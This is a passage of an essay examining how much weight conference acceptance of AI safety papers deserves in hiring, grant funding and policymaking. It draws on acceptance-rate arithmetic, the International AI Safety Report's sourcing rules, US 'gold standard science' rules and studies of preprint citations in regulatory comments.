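Persistence distorts the count in a similar way. A researcher who submits each of four papers once, with a 30% chance each time, can expect 1.2 acceptances. An equally able colleague who submits each paper up to three times can expect 2.6, and has only a 1% chance of getting none. Comparing researchers by number of acceptances is therefore unfair to safety researchers who post a preprint and move on to the next problem because they think conferences take too much time.

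The lack of an acceptance is very weak evidence about a newcomer. ICLR 2027 allows each author only one submission on which no author is qualified to review, and in 2026 it accepted such papers at about half the usual rate. If a stronger newcomer has a 20% chance of acceptance with that one paper and a weaker newcomer has a 10% chance, the lack of an acceptance multiplies the odds that a newcomer is the stronger one by 0.89.

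Co-authorship is a further problem because the committee judges the paper, not each person's share in it. One accepted paper with six authors adds a line to six CVs. The ICLR organisers admit that their limit on newcomers gives qualified reviewers a reason to sell their names to teams that need one, and they ask people to report such offers. Asking an applicant to explain one experiment in detail would reveal more about who did the work than another line on the CV.

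### Luck averages out but bias does not

A long record reduces the effect of luck but not of a preference that committees share. Suppose committees give papers on one safety topic a 24% chance of acceptance and equally good papers on another a 30% chance. (The median gap between topics with similar scores at ICLR 2026 was six points, though much of it was probably chance.) After four submissions, luck typically moves a researcher's acceptance rate up or down by about 23 points, which would hide the bias. After 100 submissions, luck moves it by less than 5 points, and the 6-point gap remains. An employer would then have good statistical grounds for the false conclusion that researchers on the first topic are worse.

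The direction of any such bias in safety research is unknown. It could also favour safety researchers, for instance if reviewers like papers that break a famous model's defences. Their long lists of acceptances would then make them look better than they are.

Conference decisions are also limited evidence of a paper's importance. An employer who saw enough of them could learn almost exactly what committees think of a researcher's papers and still not know whether any of the papers reduced the risk of harm.

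### Grants

A funder has to judge both a plan and the people who will carry it out. Suppose the refusal team applies for money to stop attackers who retrain the model. ICML accepted the team's earlier paper, but its reviewers haven't assessed the new plan, which may be much harder than the earlier work. The acceptance is some evidence that the team can finish a project and explain it clearly.

Arbuzov and colleagues write that funders, hiring committees and promotion panels treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence that a paper is good, but do not measure how much weight any of these groups gives it. Nobody appears to have compared successful and unsuccessful applications to public or philanthropic AI safety funders to see whether conference acceptance makes a difference.

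Public funders can require peer review without requiring conference acceptance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to follow nine principles of "gold standard science", one of which is unbiased peer review (*Restoring Gold Standard Science*, 2025). The US Treasury's *Tenets of Gold Standard Science* applies this principle at several stages of research, including the proposal. An agency can therefore have experts review the refusal team's plan, whether or not conferences accepted the team's earlier papers.

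There is some evidence that reviewing proposals works. Li and Agha (2015) studied projects funded by the US National Institutes of Health between 1980 and 2008 and found that those with better review scores produced more publications and citations. The study covers medical research, and citations are as poor a measure of benefits to patients as they are of safety. Still, the reviewers judged the plans that the money would pay for, so their scores are more relevant to a grant than conference reviewers' opinions of older work.

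A rule that only researchers with an accepted paper may apply would make a funder miss many people who do important work. In the earlier example, where reviewers' shared opinion had a correlation of 0.3 with importance, 44% of the most important tenth of papers got in. The rule would exclude the researchers who wrote the other 56%, unless they had another accepted paper. If researchers had submitted only half of these important papers, the rule would exclude those who wrote 78% of them.

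Funders can also overweight acceptance by counting it twice without noticing. Suppose an expert thinks the refusal paper has a 60% chance of being correct, then learns that ICML accepted it and raises this to 75%, using a likelihood ratio of 2. The expert reports 75% to the funder, who also knows about the acceptance and multiplies the odds by 2 again. The funder arrives at 86%, although each of them reasoned sensibly with the information they had. Asking experts for their opinion before they learn where a paper appeared avoids this. If a foundation did so for half of its application files, by leaving out the venues, it could also run the experiment described above on its own reviewers.

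### What policymakers ask for

Governments have published more of their rules, and two prominent sets do not require acceptance. One set covers the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that governments requested at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The rules for its first edition, published in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), state that writers should cite only high-quality sources, but that not all of these will be peer-reviewed, because the field is developing so fast.

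The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) defines a high-quality source as one that makes an original contribution, engages thoroughly with earlier work, discusses objections in good faith, explains and defends its methods, and is open about their limitations. The source must also have been influential among scientists. The definition doesn't mention peer review or whether anyone has reproduced the result. Someone has to read a paper to judge it by most of these standards. Influence is easier to look up, but it has some of the same faults as acceptance, and it favours popular topics and older papers.

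The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), relies more on its own review process. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A panel with nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then commented on the full text. An asterisk on a reference number marks a source from an AI company, which alerts readers to a possible conflict of interest but does not show whether the source was peer reviewed.

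The US order on gold standard science gives peer review a larger role, but only as one of several considerations. Agencies must apply a "weight of scientific evidence" approach when they use scientific information to make decisions. The Federal Register text defines this as judging each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, considering at least its study design, fitness for purpose, replicability, peer review, and the transparency and reliability of its data.

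An agency that wanted to cite the refusal paper could count ICML's review in the paper's favour. It would then have to ask whether anyone could replicate the fall from 40% to 5%, and whether a test on disguised requests is fit for deciding how to stop determined attackers. An official who followed this definition would not give too much weight to the acceptance. However, the order may not apply to much of the research on weapons and cyberattacks, because agency heads decide how far it covers their national security work.

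Publications can also count in immigration decisions. Under the US regulation *8 CFR 204.5*, a person can apply for permanent residence on the basis of "extraordinary ability", usually by meeting at least three of ten criteria. One is having written scholarly articles "in professional or major trade publications or other major media", which doesn't mention conference papers but seems broad enough to include them. Another is having judged other people's work, so reviewing for a conference might also help an applicant. Contributions "of major significance" are a separate criterion, and an applicant cannot assume that an accepted paper meets it. The regulation therefore separates publication from importance, perhaps more clearly than many hiring committees do.

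### What evidence reaches policymakers

Written rules may differ from what officials do. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) studied the evidence that companies, universities, campaign groups and others send to the US government. They collected 2,664 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, extracted the citations with a language model, and checked whether each research article had passed peer review by the date of the comment.

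Preprints made up 41.9% of the citations to research articles (1,867 of 4,451). Their share ranged from 26.4% in comments from trade associations and coalitions to 51.0% in comments from civil society organisations. The differences between types of commenter were no longer significant after Tran and colleagues adjusted for comment length and variation between individual organisations.

People who try to influence AI policy do not restrict themselves to reviewed work, but it is harder to tell whether they prefer it. A preprint share of 41.9% would mean that commenters favoured reviewed papers if 60% of the relevant research existed only as preprints, but that they favoured preprints if the true figure was 30%. Nobody knows which figure is closer. Of the 921 different preprints they cited, 401 later passed peer review. The rest had not necessarily failed it, since many were recent.

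The study also covers only what commenters sent, so it cannot show what officials believed. Tran and colleagues note that Love analyzed 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Research of any kind made up a small part of many comments. Businesses cited roughly one research article for every six websites. A regulator worried about the quality of this evidence would gain more from checking the websites than from sorting the papers by venue.

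Suh, Bang and Han (2025), in *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, found that preprint citations also rose in academic papers on AI and policy in the United States, Europe and South Korea between 2015 and 2024. They write that US and South Korean policy documents cite preprints too, while official European Union texts rely heavily on peer-reviewed work. But they counted citations only in academic papers, so their evidence for the contrast between governments is only a few examples.

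Some reviews of AI safety research exclude all work that has not been peer reviewed. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) surveyed only peer-reviewed papers to ensure a standard of quality, and acknowledges that this leaves out a significant part of the field, including discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. A policymaker who assumed such a survey covered the whole field would be giving acceptance a great deal of weight, even without looking at where any paper was published.

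### The cost of waiting for review

A policymaker who insists on conference acceptance also has to wait for it. Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may impose measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed to harm.

ICML takes thirteen weeks to decide. If each attempt takes about four months, including the wait for the next conference's deadline, a paper with a 50% chance per submission takes eight months on average to get in, and one with a 30% chance takes about thirteen. Journals can be slower. Suh and colleagues cite a range of six months to two years for peer review.

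AI models change a great deal while a paper is in review. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, compared with less than ten minutes a year earlier. If a paper on the dangers of coding agents had spent that year in review, it would have described agents limited to tasks about a third as long as those agents could complete when it was published. Bengio and colleagues considered evidence published up to the end of November 2025, and they would have missed much of the research from the preceding months if they had accepted only reviewed papers.

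Waiting for the conference's decision is worthwhile only if it could change what the policymaker does. Suppose she thinks a preprint has a 60% chance of being correct. If half of rejected papers contain a substantive mistake, one of the assumptions tried earlier, an acceptance would raise her estimate to 74% and a rejection would lower it to 55%. If she is willing to act on anything above 50%, she will act whatever the committee decides, so she gains nothing by waiting. If she needs 70%, perhaps because the measure is expensive and hard to reverse, she will act only if the paper is accepted. Even then, she might learn more in less time from a quick replication.

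Some evidence will never go through peer review. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, reported on a meeting of experts about how to reach international scientific agreement on AI risks. It concluded that rigour requires an emphasis on peer-reviewed research, but that this emphasis excludes the most current information, which AI companies keep to themselves. A government that wants to know what a company's unreleased model can do has to test the model itself or have someone it trusts do so.

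### Do some people give acceptance too little weight?

Parts of the AI safety community may give acceptance too little weight. A doctoral researcher in the field argued in an online essay that funders and policymakers should focus on peer-reviewed work and disregard the usual reasons for avoiding review, such as that it is slow or that outsiders won't understand the work.

He described how an idea can become accepted without peer review. Someone publishes a forum post that makes a claim seem intuitive, and readers agree that it is worth looking into. They discuss it so often that it starts to sound plausible, and other researchers then build on it. Nobody has had to defend the claim to a sceptical stranger. He did not object to researchers exploring unreviewed ideas that would be important if true, but he did object to governments basing policy on them.

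As an example of neglect, he mentioned one of his own papers, which a leading conference on AI theory had accepted. The paper proved that a certain kind of agent, with one setting high enough, would reach human-level intelligence without trying to kill everyone. His forum post about it had received 22 votes and one comment. Readers may have underrated the result because they paid too little attention to conferences. But they may also have doubted that real systems would meet the theorem's assumptions, an objection Turner eventually made to his own theorem about power. The case doesn't show which explanation is right, and the paper's author was not a neutral judge of its merit.

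A philosopher made a related complaint about effective altruism, a movement whose members fund and carry out much AI safety research. Forum comments arrive after publication, and the people who write them are rarely leading specialists. When a foundation commissions reviews, it often tells the authors who the reviewers are, which gives the reviewers a reason to be polite. The foundation also almost always publishes the work anyway.

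Conference reviewers are anonymous and can stop a paper from appearing, so they avoid some of these problems. But the philosopher had in mind senior specialists who send a paper back for several rounds of revision, which is closer to how journals work than to how conferences do. ICML doesn't require reviewers to be senior or papers to go through several rounds of revision. Praise for peer review in general therefore does not fully apply to acceptance at NeurIPS.

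The best argument for giving acceptance more weight is that it comes from outside the applicant's circle. Suppose a trusted colleague's recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 3. If a second colleague recommends the same paper only because the first one did, the combined ratio is still 3, but a funder who treats the two as independent will calculate 9. An acceptance with a ratio of 1.5, from reviewers who have never met either colleague, raises the combined ratio from 3 to 4.5. In a small field where many people know each other and read the same forums, that outside opinion may add more evidence than a third or fourth recommendation.

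Acceptance may also be more useful as evidence when people cite papers they helped to produce. In the comments that Tran and colleagues studied, 64% of businesses' citations to their own research were to preprints (75 of 117), compared with 39% for universities. A regulator who reads a company's unreviewed paper about the safety of its own products has no sign that anyone without a stake has examined it.

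It is as hard to show that people give acceptance too little weight as it is to show that they give it too much. A reader who ignored an acceptance would be worse at predicting a second committee's decision, but few funders need to predict that. The likelihood ratio for correctness might be as low as 1, which would mean that acceptance is no evidence that a paper is correct and that readers should ignore it when judging correctness. For now, only people who react extremely, such as the hypothetical reviewers who went from 60% to 90%, are clearly making a mistake.
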